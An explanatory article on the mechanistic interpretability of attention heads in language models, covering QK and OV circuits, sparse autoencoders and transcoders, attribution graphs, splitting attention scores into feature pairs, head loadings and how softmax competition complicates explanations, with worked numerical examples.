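# Why explaining attention in language models still takes manual work: competition for attention and the number of feature pairs

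## What has to be explained about an attention head?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal computations of neural networks relate to what the networks do. Much of it concerns the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, units called attention heads move information from one place in a text to another, an operation called attention. To explain a head on a given text, a researcher has to determine which words it attends to, what information it moves from them, and why it attends to those words and not others. Explaining why is the hard part and still takes a good deal of manual work.

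A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out a way of describing this process that later work has largely kept. Each token position has a residual stream, the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

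A standard layer adds to the residual stream twice. If $x$ stands for the residual stream at all positions, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

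### One head, step by step

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard formulas for a single head. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer. Position $i$, for which the head gathers information, is the query position. Every position $j$ from which it may take information is a key position; in the usual language model these are position $i$ itself and the positions before it. The head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, keys and values:

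$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

These vectors are much shorter than the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers long, and their length is the head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is the attention score of that key position:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns all the scores for one query position into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

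$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Finally the head averages the values according to these weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix to produce what it adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

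$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query-key or QK circuit determines where the head attends. The output-value or OV circuit determines what it copies from there.

The two circuits can be studied separately, and Elhage and colleagues justified this with a thought experiment. They imagined running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights fixed as constants. In the second run the QK circuits have no effect, and a model made only of attention layers becomes a linear function of its tokens, which is much easier to analyze. The first attribution graphs also "froze" attention in this way, which left the attention weights unexplained, and later work has tried to fill that gap.

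### Features, and graphs of features

The vectors in these formulas have no labels, and single neurons are a poor guide to what they mean because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any geometric structure in a model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Work on attention usually uses the term more narrowly, for a direction in the activations that is found by dictionary learning, is active on few inputs, and often has a readable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

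The simplest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For the residual stream at position $i$,

$$x_i = \sum_f a_{f,i}\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_{f,i}$ is how strongly the feature is active at this position (zero for nearly all features), $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. The error has no readable meaning, so anything the model computes using it stays unexplained.

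While an SAE describes a state of the model, a transcoder describes a step of the computation. It is a sparse network that learns to imitate the MLP by using features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained such transcoders with up to 30 million features on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The imitation is far from perfect. On an 18-layer test model, replacing every MLP with the largest transcoder trained on that model left the most likely next token unchanged for half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or gave its prediction a very high probability.

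Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs from the transcoder features, each covering one prompt and one output token. The nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the transcoder's errors and the candidate outputs, and the edges show how much each node contributed to later ones. Around a hundred features are active at each token position, so the full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and an algorithm prunes it to the most influential part. The pruned graph can be quite legible. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe one from the small open model Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In this graph, features for Texas activate features that promote the word "Austin", and there are also shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

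### Why the first graphs held attention fixed

An edge in such a graph is only meaningful if one can say how much a source contributed without first settling what every other feature was doing. Linearity gives this guarantee, and attention breaks it. Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$, with activation $a_s$ and output direction $d_s$, and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, whose input direction is $u_t$. The part of the edge that passes through a single head is

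$$a_s \cdot A_{ij} \cdot u_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s.$$

If $A_{ij}$ is a constant, doubling $a_s$ doubles the contribution. In the real model, $A_{ij}$ depends on the features at position $i$, at position $j$ and, through the softmax, at all the other key positions, so the contribution is not generally proportional to $a_s$. Ameisen and colleagues therefore took the attention weights from the original model's run on the prompt and held them fixed, along with the denominators of the normalisation steps. The total input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

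The price is that the graphs include the OV circuits and ignore the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the loss with this prompt:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text ending in "Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from features for the earlier token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. This means the model said "Sally" because a head attended to the earlier "Sally", which is easy to guess without a graph. It is more interesting that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time, and that "Aunt" is again the latest token. Heads that complete a repeated sequence in this way are called induction heads, and earlier studies of two-layer models had already explained them. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards here.

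A reader can at least guess the mechanism in the Aunt Sally example. The researchers also give a harder case, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter itself and to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Investigating further by hand, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers and showed, by intervening on them, that they matter, but they still called their account of the mechanism conjecture.

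The published successes make these omissions easy to underestimate because Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central. They report many other prompts on which the missing QK circuits made the graphs "essentially useless". Their validation experiments also could not show any effect that a feature has by redirecting attention, because they kept the attention weights at their old values when they suppressed a feature to test a graph.

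A graph with frozen attention also adds all heads together, so an edge does not show which heads carried it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) fills both gaps. It computes each head's share of an edge, called its head loading, and uses QK attribution to split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

### Two obstacles, and two things called competition

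Splitting a score does not yet yield an automatic explanation. One obstacle is that a head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among positions. The denominator of the softmax contains the scores of all key positions, so the score of "Sally" alone does not determine how much attention "Sally" gets. A complete explanation must also cover why the head did not attend to "visiting", "sad" or the first "Aunt", and the decisive feature may be one that lowered the score of a competing position. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they had no way to pick out the important inhibitory effects "without manual inspection". The problem was still open in May 2026, when Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, presented an interactive tool for studying heads. They point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to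 A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A the higher score. They would not have seen such a rule because they had examined one query position and one key position at a time.

The other obstacle is the number of feature pairs. An attention score multiplies something at the query position by something at the key position. Leaving aside biases and errors, a query-side feature therefore affects the score only in combination with key-side features, so the features have to be interpreted in pairs. A dictionary of 1,000 features allows a million pairs, and doubling the dictionary quadruples the count. Each head also has its own $W_{QK}$, so a pair that matters in one head may be irrelevant in another.

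In the softmax, key positions compete for attention within a single head. People also speak of heads competing with each other, but that is a different matter and needs different evidence, because heads don't share a softmax. If one head gives 90% of its attention to "Sally", another head in the same layer can do the same, and their outputs are added together. Heads can, however, duplicate each other's function, push the output in opposite directions, or compensate when another head is missing. Elhage and colleagues warned that a head might show no connection between two tokens only because another head handles that connection.

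Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads to change its behaviour on the Aunt Sally prompt. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect a "hydra" effect, in which heads in later layers compensate by beginning to attend once an earlier head stops, but they left a closer study for later.

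Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one attentional behaviour can be spread over several heads, none of which shows it alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

Confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions from experiments. Suppose a researcher removes a feature from one head's QK circuit and the model's answer stays the same. The feature may have had little effect on that head's attention weights because the rival scores were low. Or the head may have stopped attending while another head compensated. The researcher can distinguish these cases by looking at all the scores within the head, but can't identify the other head that way.

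### What counts as manual

Much of the arithmetic is already automatic. HeadVis lists the contributing features in real time for a given head, query position and key position. Everything before and after this step is still manual.

Someone has to choose which head to explain. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced browsable pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, an average of about a thousand per model. Software can rank heads by a metric, such as how often they attend in the pattern typical of induction, but this only finds heads with the behaviour the metric measures. Head loadings narrow the choice when a researcher starts from one edge of an attribution graph.

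Next, someone has to choose which tokens to compare. Luger and colleagues were reading examples for one induction head when they noticed strong attention from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so literal repetition could not be the reason. This oddity prompted them to have the software calculate the attribution, which paired a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

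A person also has to read the list of feature pairs and decide what each feature means, which features belong together and which to ignore. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate parts of this for their attribution graphs. They generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method of grouping features covered all the cases they needed. To test the explanation, a person then decides which features to strengthen or suppress, in which heads, and what change in the model's output would count against the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that grouping features, finding key pathways and running validation experiments might be made more systematic or even automatic, and they ask whether agents built on language models could run the whole cycle of hypothesis and test.

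## How is an attention score split into pairs of features?

Before the softmax, an attention score is a bilinear function of the residual streams at the query and key positions, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is held fixed. If a dictionary decomposes each residual stream into a sum of features, the score expands into a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ expands into $ac+ad+bc+bd$. QK attribution is the list of these pairs and how much each contributes to the score.

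Before the method was named, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, wrote attention scores in OpenAI's small model GPT-2 as a double sum over features. Kamath and colleagues applied the same algebra to Claude 3.5 Haiku and connected it to attribution graphs.

### Multiplying out the score

For one head, let

$$B(u,v)=\frac{u^\top W_{QK}\,v}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

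be the score the head would give if the query position held only the vector $u$ and the key position only the vector $v$. The actual score is then $s_{ij}=B(x_i,x_j)$. An SAE on the residual stream gives

$$x_i=\sum_f a_{f,i}\,d_f+b+\varepsilon_i,\qquad x_j=\sum_g a_{g,j}\,d_g+b+\varepsilon_j.$$

Substituting both sums and multiplying out yields

$$s_{ij}=\underbrace{\sum_f\sum_g a_{f,i}\,a_{g,j}\,B(d_f,d_g)}_{\text{feature and feature}}+\underbrace{\sum_f a_{f,i}\,B(d_f,b)+\sum_g a_{g,j}\,B(b,d_g)}_{\text{feature and bias}}+\underbrace{B(b,b)}_{\text{bias and bias}}+E_{ij}.$$

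The last term, $E_{ij}$, is the sum of all products that have an SAE error on at least one side. It equals $B(\varepsilon_i,x_j)+B(\hat x_i,\varepsilon_j)$, where $\hat x_i$ is the part of $x_i$ that the SAE captures.

Each feature-feature term is the product of two activations and $B(d_f,d_g)$. The activations depend on the text, but $B(d_f,d_g)$ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, so in a model like GPT-2 it is the same on every prompt. It can be positive or negative, and its sign can differ between heads. Kamath and colleagues found that a pair of features for "yellow" and "banana" raised the score in some heads and lowered it in others. $B(d_f,d_g)$ and $B(d_g,d_f)$ are different numbers, because a feature that increases a token's attention to names need not increase the attention that token receives from tokens that attend to names.

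Ge and colleagues examine an induction head in GPT-2 on the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", the head attends to the first "M", and the model predicts another "M". The largest terms in the attention score mostly pair a query-side feature for the token "Web" with a key-side feature that is active when the previous token was "Web".

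The feature-bias terms describe preferences that depend on only one of the two tokens. Another GPT-2 head studied by Ge and colleagues attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, and they trace this mainly to a bias term that interacts with the bracket features. Many heads also have their own bias vectors in the query and key calculations, and these add more terms of the same kinds.

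Because the list includes the error, its terms add up to the score exactly, even when most of the score comes from $E_{ij}$ and stays unexplained. The number of separate errors depends on which activations the SAEs are trained on. Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on the word embedding and on each attention and MLP output. This shows the layer where a feature entered the residual stream, but it leaves a separate error for each component. Kamath and colleagues used one SAE for the whole residual stream at each layer, so each side of the score has a single error.

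### An example with numbers

Suppose a head is computing the score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" in the prompt about Aunt Sally. All the numbers here are invented. Two features are active at the query position, "title before a name" with activation 2 and "aunt or uncle" with activation 3. Two are active at the key position, "first name" with activation 4 and "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 2. Let the head's coefficients for the four pairs be as follows:

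- $B$(title, first name) = 0.25
- $B$(title, name of aunt or uncle) = 0.05
- $B$(aunt or uncle, first name) = −0.05
- $B$(aunt or uncle, name of aunt or uncle) = 0.5

The first pair contributes $2\times4\times0.25=2.0$ and the last $3\times2\times0.5=3.0$. With some values for the bias terms added, the contributions form this table:

| Query side ↓ / key side → | First name | Name of aunt or uncle | Bias |
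|---|---|---|---|
| Title before a name | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Aunt or uncle | −0.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Bias | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The nine entries sum to 4.7. If the error terms add another 0.3, the score is 5.0.

A researcher can sort the nine entries by size, or first add up each row and column to get one number per feature, its marginal contribution. The list of marginals is shorter, but the sums hide opposing effects. For example, the query-side feature "aunt or uncle" has a marginal of 2.7, even though it contributes −0.6 with "first name".

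Marginals also can't simply be added together. If the error terms are left unchanged, removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key position removes its column and lowers the score by 3.3. Removing "aunt or uncle" from the query position removes its row and lowers the score by 2.7. Removing both lowers the score by 3.0 rather than 6.0, because the row and column share an entry of 3.0, which can only be removed once.

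### Normalisation and position

The derivation assumed that the head multiplies the residual stream directly by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Most models normalise the residual stream first. A common version divides the vector by its root mean square $r(x)$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$:

$$\tilde x=\frac{\gamma\odot x}{r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

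The divisor $r$ depends on all the features, so dividing by it is not a linear step. The simplest linear approximation holds $r$ at its value on the prompt. Each feature direction $d_f$ then becomes $\gamma\odot d_f/r(x_i)$, and the product can be expanded as before. If the normalisation layer adds a bias, Kamath and colleagues fold it into the bias term. The sum is still exact for this prompt, but it does not give the exact effect of changing a feature. For example, the list of contributions does not show that strengthening a feature the head ignores would increase $r$ and shrink every other contribution.

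Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study how features affect the next layer's queries and keys from the weights alone. Without a prompt, they have no recorded value of $r$, so they normalise each feature direction by itself. They list this among the modelling choices that a reader may reasonably question. To support it, they compare how normalised and unnormalised scores rank the features.

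Position needs a different adjustment. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so position is one more component to multiply out. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to how far apart the tokens are. In the notation used here, the formula in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_K x_j)^\top R^{\,i-j}\,W_Q x_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

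The matrix $R$ splits the head's space into planes and rotates each plane by its own angle for every token of distance. With the original settings, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token, and the slowest plane in a head of dimension 64 turns by about 0.00013 radians. Suppose a query vector and a key vector point the same way before the rotation. If they lie in the fastest plane, their product is almost exactly negated at a distance of three tokens ($\cos 3\approx-0.99$), whereas in the slowest plane it falls by less than 1% over a thousand tokens.

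For any given query position and key position, the score is still bilinear, so QK attribution still works. But the coefficient of a feature pair now depends on the distance, so a researcher can't assume that a pair with a large effect between neighbouring words has the same effect between words a paragraph apart. Some models instead use ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each token of distance. This doesn't change the coefficients and adds only one constant to the list.

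Rotation also complicates the software for tracing circuits through attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a revised tracing method. The earlier version needed separate matrices for different positions and an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to handle biases. The new version handles both biases and rotation with one matrix per head, so the vectors that the matrix multiplies have to carry the position information. This works only if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ lose no direction of the head's query or key space, which was true in the models studied.

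Kamath and colleagues derive QK attribution only for plain attention, but they expect it to extend to all the common attention designs they know of. Their analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt leaves out position, though they note that position probably matters there, because "Sally" should attend to the most recent title when a text mentions several names with titles.

### Which heads carried an edge?

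A large model has many heads, and a score is only worth explaining if the head's attention was used for something. Kamath and colleagues therefore start from an edge in an attribution graph and calculate how much of it each head carried. In their graphs the nodes are SAE features, and an edge between features in neighbouring layers has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one through the residual connection. If the source feature $s$ is at position $j$ and the target feature $t$ at position $i$, the part that passes through attention is

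$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,A^{h}_{ij}\;d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,d_s.$$

Each term of the sum is the head loading of one head. It combines the attention weight, which comes from the QK circuit, with an OV factor, which measures how well the OV circuit turns the source feature's direction into the target's. Suppose $a_s=4$ and $a_t=2$. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.2 has a loading of 1.44, while a head with an attention weight of 0.1 and an OV factor of 1.5 has a loading of 1.2. A third head could also put 90% of its attention on the same token but have a loading of zero because it copies something else.

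*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, used the term "loading" earlier in a different sense. It trained multi-token transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an attention layer by moving features between positions. Each feature has a "head loading vector", a learned mixture of the heads' attention patterns that stays the same on every prompt, whereas the loadings of Kamath and colleagues are specific to one edge on one prompt.

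The Aunt Sally prompt shows how head loadings and QK attribution work together. For the model to find "Sally" again, the token "Sally" must first receive the information that "Aunt" came before it. The graph has many edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", but most connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. The head loadings show that nearly all the strong edges go through the same few heads. QK attribution shows that the attention scores in these heads come mostly from query-side "first name" features paired with key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

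### Why distant layers cause trouble

The loading formula only works for neighbouring layers. In a graph made of transcoder features, an edge can span many layers, and its weight is a sum over every route through attention heads and residual connections that links the two features. At each layer in between, the information can pass through any one of the heads or skip the layer's attention altogether. With 12 heads per layer, as in the smallest GPT-2, that makes 13 options per layer. Over five layers there are

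$$13^5=371{,}293$$

routes, and over ten layers about 138 billion. This counts only the choice of heads. A route through two heads can also stop at any token between the source and the target, which multiplies the number again.

The total over all these routes is easy to compute. With attention frozen, five layers of attention act as the product

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{5}\Big(I+\sum_{h=1}^{12}A^{\ell,h}\otimes W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\Big),$$

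where $I$ is the skip connection and $\otimes$ indicates that $A$ mixes the positions while $W_{OV}$ transforms the vectors. A computer can apply the five brackets one after another without ever writing out the 371,293 products. Only a researcher who wants to know which route or head was responsible has to separate them.

One answer is to search for the strong routes and ignore the rest. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) work backwards from the target feature. At each step they extend the current routes by one feature or head and keep only the routes with the largest attributions. This is fast, but it can miss an effect made up of many weak routes.

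Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoid listing routes. They compute an edge's total weight, compute it again with one head blocked, and take the difference as that head's share:

$$\text{share}_h=w_{s\to t}-w_{s\to t}^{\,(h\ \text{blocked})}.$$

This method covers routes of any length through the head. A route through two heads counts towards both, so the shares may not add up to the total. The method is also slow because the calculation has to be repeated for each head, and one attribution graph on ordinary GPT-2 took several hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the output "small".

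Kamath and colleagues instead shorten the routes, by adding feature nodes often enough that no edge can pass through two heads in a row. They experimented with three ways of doing this:

- multi-token transcoders in place of the attention layers
- SAEs on the output of every attention layer, alongside the transcoders for the MLPs
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer

They chose the third because, with the other two, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. With an SAE at every layer, each edge covers only one layer, so in a model with 12 heads per layer an edge has at most 12 head loadings, though several heads can still share it. The long routes still exist as chains of edges, with a feature at each step that a researcher can inspect.

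This choice gave Kamath and colleagues access to individual heads but made the MLP edges less reliable. Ge and colleagues emphasise that the weight between two transcoder features stays the same across inputs, so a strong connection on one prompt is likely to matter on others too. Residual-stream SAEs leave the original MLP in place between one layer's features and the next, and an attribution through it uses a gradient, the slope of the MLP's response on this prompt. That slope can mislead. Suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If one feature contributes +2 to the input and another −3, the neuron is off and the slope is zero, so both features get no attribution, even though removing the second would switch the neuron on. Kamath and colleagues accept the risk that these attributions will be hard to interpret or valid only very close to the prompt under study.

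### The multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues returned to the question about the end of World War II with a hypothesis about what the earlier graph had left out. They proposed that attention first copies the letter "B" onto the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is active. A feature at the final position then matches the "correct answer" feature, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the letter from there. This leads later heads to attend to the "B" token itself. They could not test this hypothesis with the frozen graph.

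Head loadings showed that a fairly small set of heads was responsible for the relevant edges. Luger and colleagues describe the important pair as a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key-side feature for "correct answer". The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues conclude that these heads tend to attend to correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice.

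Kamath and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the "correct answer" features on the key side. They suppressed these features on the tokens of answer B, first alone, then while adding them to the tokens of answer A, and then while adding them to those of answer C. Each answer's tokens run from its content to the start of the next answer's content. Adding the features to a wrong answer is a more demanding test than suppression alone, because suppression could disrupt the model in many ways, while the added features should shift the model toward that specific answer if the explanation is right. They consider the mechanism validated.

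The explanation covers how the model selects the answer it has marked as correct, but not how it knows that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features come from features on the same token that represent 1945 as the end of the war, and from "end of World War 2" features on the question's tokens. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

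Naming the head after this prompt would also be wrong. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these answer-selecting heads on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, they found similar matches between "about to produce this" and "this is the relevant content", but with different features in each. A QK attribution explains a head's score on one prompt, and other prompts may need other feature pairs.

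### Two reasons for one score

In a variation on the Aunt Sally prompt, the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate interactions behind the attention to "Sue". In one, query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for a token that comes after "Mary". In the other, query-side "name of aunt or uncle" features interact with key-side features of the same kind. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak.

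The weak cross terms rule out a simpler explanation. Arrange the four contributions in a table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q\\ r & t\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $p$ and $t$ are the two strong interactions, and $q$ and $r$ are the cross terms. If the head measured only one quality, such as a general "fit" between the tokens, each entry in the table would be one number for the query-side feature times one number for the key-side feature. The table would then have rank 1, and $pt$ would equal $qr$. But $p$ and $t$ are large while $q$ and $r$ are near zero, so the rank is at least 2, which means the head adds up at least two independent reasons for attending to "Sue".

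Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification". They saw several other kinds of interaction, including one between the query-side bias and general name features on the key side. This suggests that these heads favour names regardless of the query. Someone who stops at the first convincing pair would miss these other interactions, and an experiment that removes one interaction may leave enough of the others for the head to keep attending.

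Interventions can show which side of a pair matters more. In another example, the model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). Suppressing query-side "opposite" features in the relevant heads made the model much less likely to say "grand", and it began to predict synonyms of "small" such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

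### The method as a procedure

The full method has nine steps. The brackets show whether software or a person carries each one out:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. (Computed, once per model.)
2. Run the prompt, record the features and attention weights, and build and prune the attribution graph. (Computed.)
3. Choose an edge between two positions that needs explaining. (Person.)
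4. Calculate the head loadings for that edge. (Computed.)
5. Decide how many of the heads with high loadings to examine. (Person.)
6. For each of these heads, split the score between the two positions into its terms and sort them by size. (Computed.)
7. Read the features in the largest terms, group similar ones and propose a mechanism. (Person.)
8. Choose which features to strengthen or suppress, in which heads and on which side, and decide what result would count against the mechanism. (Person. The software then runs the test.)
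9. Check the other key positions for features that kept the head from attending there. (The software can calculate the terms; a person has to find the ones that matter.)

The sorted list in step 6 covers one query position and one key position, so step 9 repeats the calculation for every other key position. Kamath and colleagues still have to pick out the important inhibitory effects from those lists by hand.

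## Why does a token's score not explain the attention it receives?

QK attribution explains one score at a time, but the softmax computes the attention weights from all the scores for a query position together. A token can therefore gain or lose attention while its own score and every feature pair that contributes to it stay the same.

### From scores to weights

Fix one query position and drop its index, so that key position $j$ has score $s_j$ and weight $A_j=e^{s_j}/\sum_m e^{s_m}$. Dividing one weight by another cancels the denominator, which leaves

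$$\log\frac{A_j}{A_m}=s_j-s_m.$$

A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much attention, and one whose score is 3 higher gets about 20 times as much. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no weight. A token with a score of 5 may therefore get nearly all of the head's attention or nearly none of it, depending on the other scores.

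The derivatives show how much each score matters for a small change:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j}=A_j(1-A_j),\qquad \frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_m}=-A_jA_m\quad(m\neq j).$$

Raising a rival's score always takes attention away from $j$, and it takes more if the rival already has a large weight.

Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a friend called Tom, and a head at a later "Aunt" can attend to only three tokens. With invented scores of 4 for "Sally", 3 for "Tom" and 1 for "visiting", the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If some feature then lowers the score of "Tom" from 3 to 0, the weight of "Sally" rises to about 0.94, although the feature pairs behind its own score are unchanged.

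Before that change, the derivatives of the weight of "Sally" were 0.21 for its own score, −0.18 for the score of "Tom" and −0.02 for that of "visiting". The score of "Tom" therefore mattered almost as much as that of "Sally". Apart from rounding, the three derivatives sum to zero, as they must if shifting all the scores together has no effect. They are reliable only for small changes. Applied to the full drop of 3 in the score of "Tom", they would give "Sally" a weight of about 1.25, which is impossible because a weight cannot exceed 1.

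It is also possible to combine all the rivals into a single number, $L_j$:

$$A_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-L_j)}},\qquad L_j=\log\sum_{m\neq j}e^{s_m}.$$

The weight is then a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of the token's score minus $L_j$. Many low-scoring tokens can together draw as much attention as one high-scoring token. A token with a score of 4 gets 85% of the attention when there are ten other tokens with a score of 0, but only 5% when there are a thousand.

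### Large contributions that change nothing

The scores in the example might come from these contributions:

| Query side × key side | "Sally" | "Tom" | "visiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story × story | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Title before a name × first name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Aunt or uncle × name of aunt or uncle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All query-side terms × bias | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The "story" pair makes the largest contribution to every score, but removing it leaves scores of 1, 0 and −2, and the weights don't change. Removing the "title" pair lowers the weight of "Sally" from 0.71 to 0.58. Removing the "aunt or uncle" pair lowers it to 0.47, even though that pair contributes half as much to the score as "title", because "Tom" does not share the contribution. Kamath and colleagues list the terms of a score by magnitude. For "Sally", that list would start with "story", which has no effect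 on the weights, and end with "aunt or uncle", which has the largest effect.

In real models, the last row of contributions corresponds to the terms that involve the SAE bias at the key position. If a model has neither normalisation nor rotary embeddings, this bias is the same at every key position, so for a given query these terms are equal for all keys and cancel. Normalisation and rotation make the terms differ between positions, and then only those differences affect attention. Terms with the bias on the query side can differ between keys even without normalisation or rotation, because they depend on the features at each key, as in the GPT-2 head that favours square brackets.

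Conversely, a token can receive the most attention even when nothing in its own score stands out. In one head that Luger and colleagues examined, the query for a country points away from the keys of that country's own cities and is nearly unrelated to the keys of foreign cities, so a foreign city in a list receives the most attention. The explanation lies in the negative contributions to the scores of the country's own cities, which the foreign city's feature pairs would not reveal.

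### What competition lets a head do

A head can use the softmax to prioritize some tokens over others. Suppose token A scores 10, token B scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0. A gets 99% of the attention and B less than 1%. In a text without A, B gets 94%. The head thus follows the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". B's score is 5 in both texts, and QK attribution would explain it the same way each time.

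Luger and colleagues want to know how often heads do this and whether it is fundamental to how attention works. They admit in their May 2026 HeadVis paper that examining one key position at a time hides every rule that works through competition.

Tokens compete for attention weights that must sum to 1, so a head must still put its attention somewhere when it finds no match. In trained language models, many heads then put most of it on the first token of the text, which every later position can attend to. Researchers call this an attention sink. If the value the head copies from that token is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

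When the first token has a high score, that score works as a threshold for the other tokens. Suppose the first token scores 6 and a hundred other tokens score 0. The first token gets 80% of the attention. If one of the other tokens matches the query well enough to score 10, it gets 98%. A weaker match that scores 4 gets only 10%, although it would get 35% if the first token also scored 0. To explain why the weaker match gets so little attention, a researcher has to look at the first token, which may have nothing to do with the meaning of the text.

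A default also lets a head respond to the absence of a token. If the head copies different information from the default token than from A, later layers can use the default's information as evidence that A did not occur. The head then attends to the default because A is missing, and no feature pair can represent a missing token.

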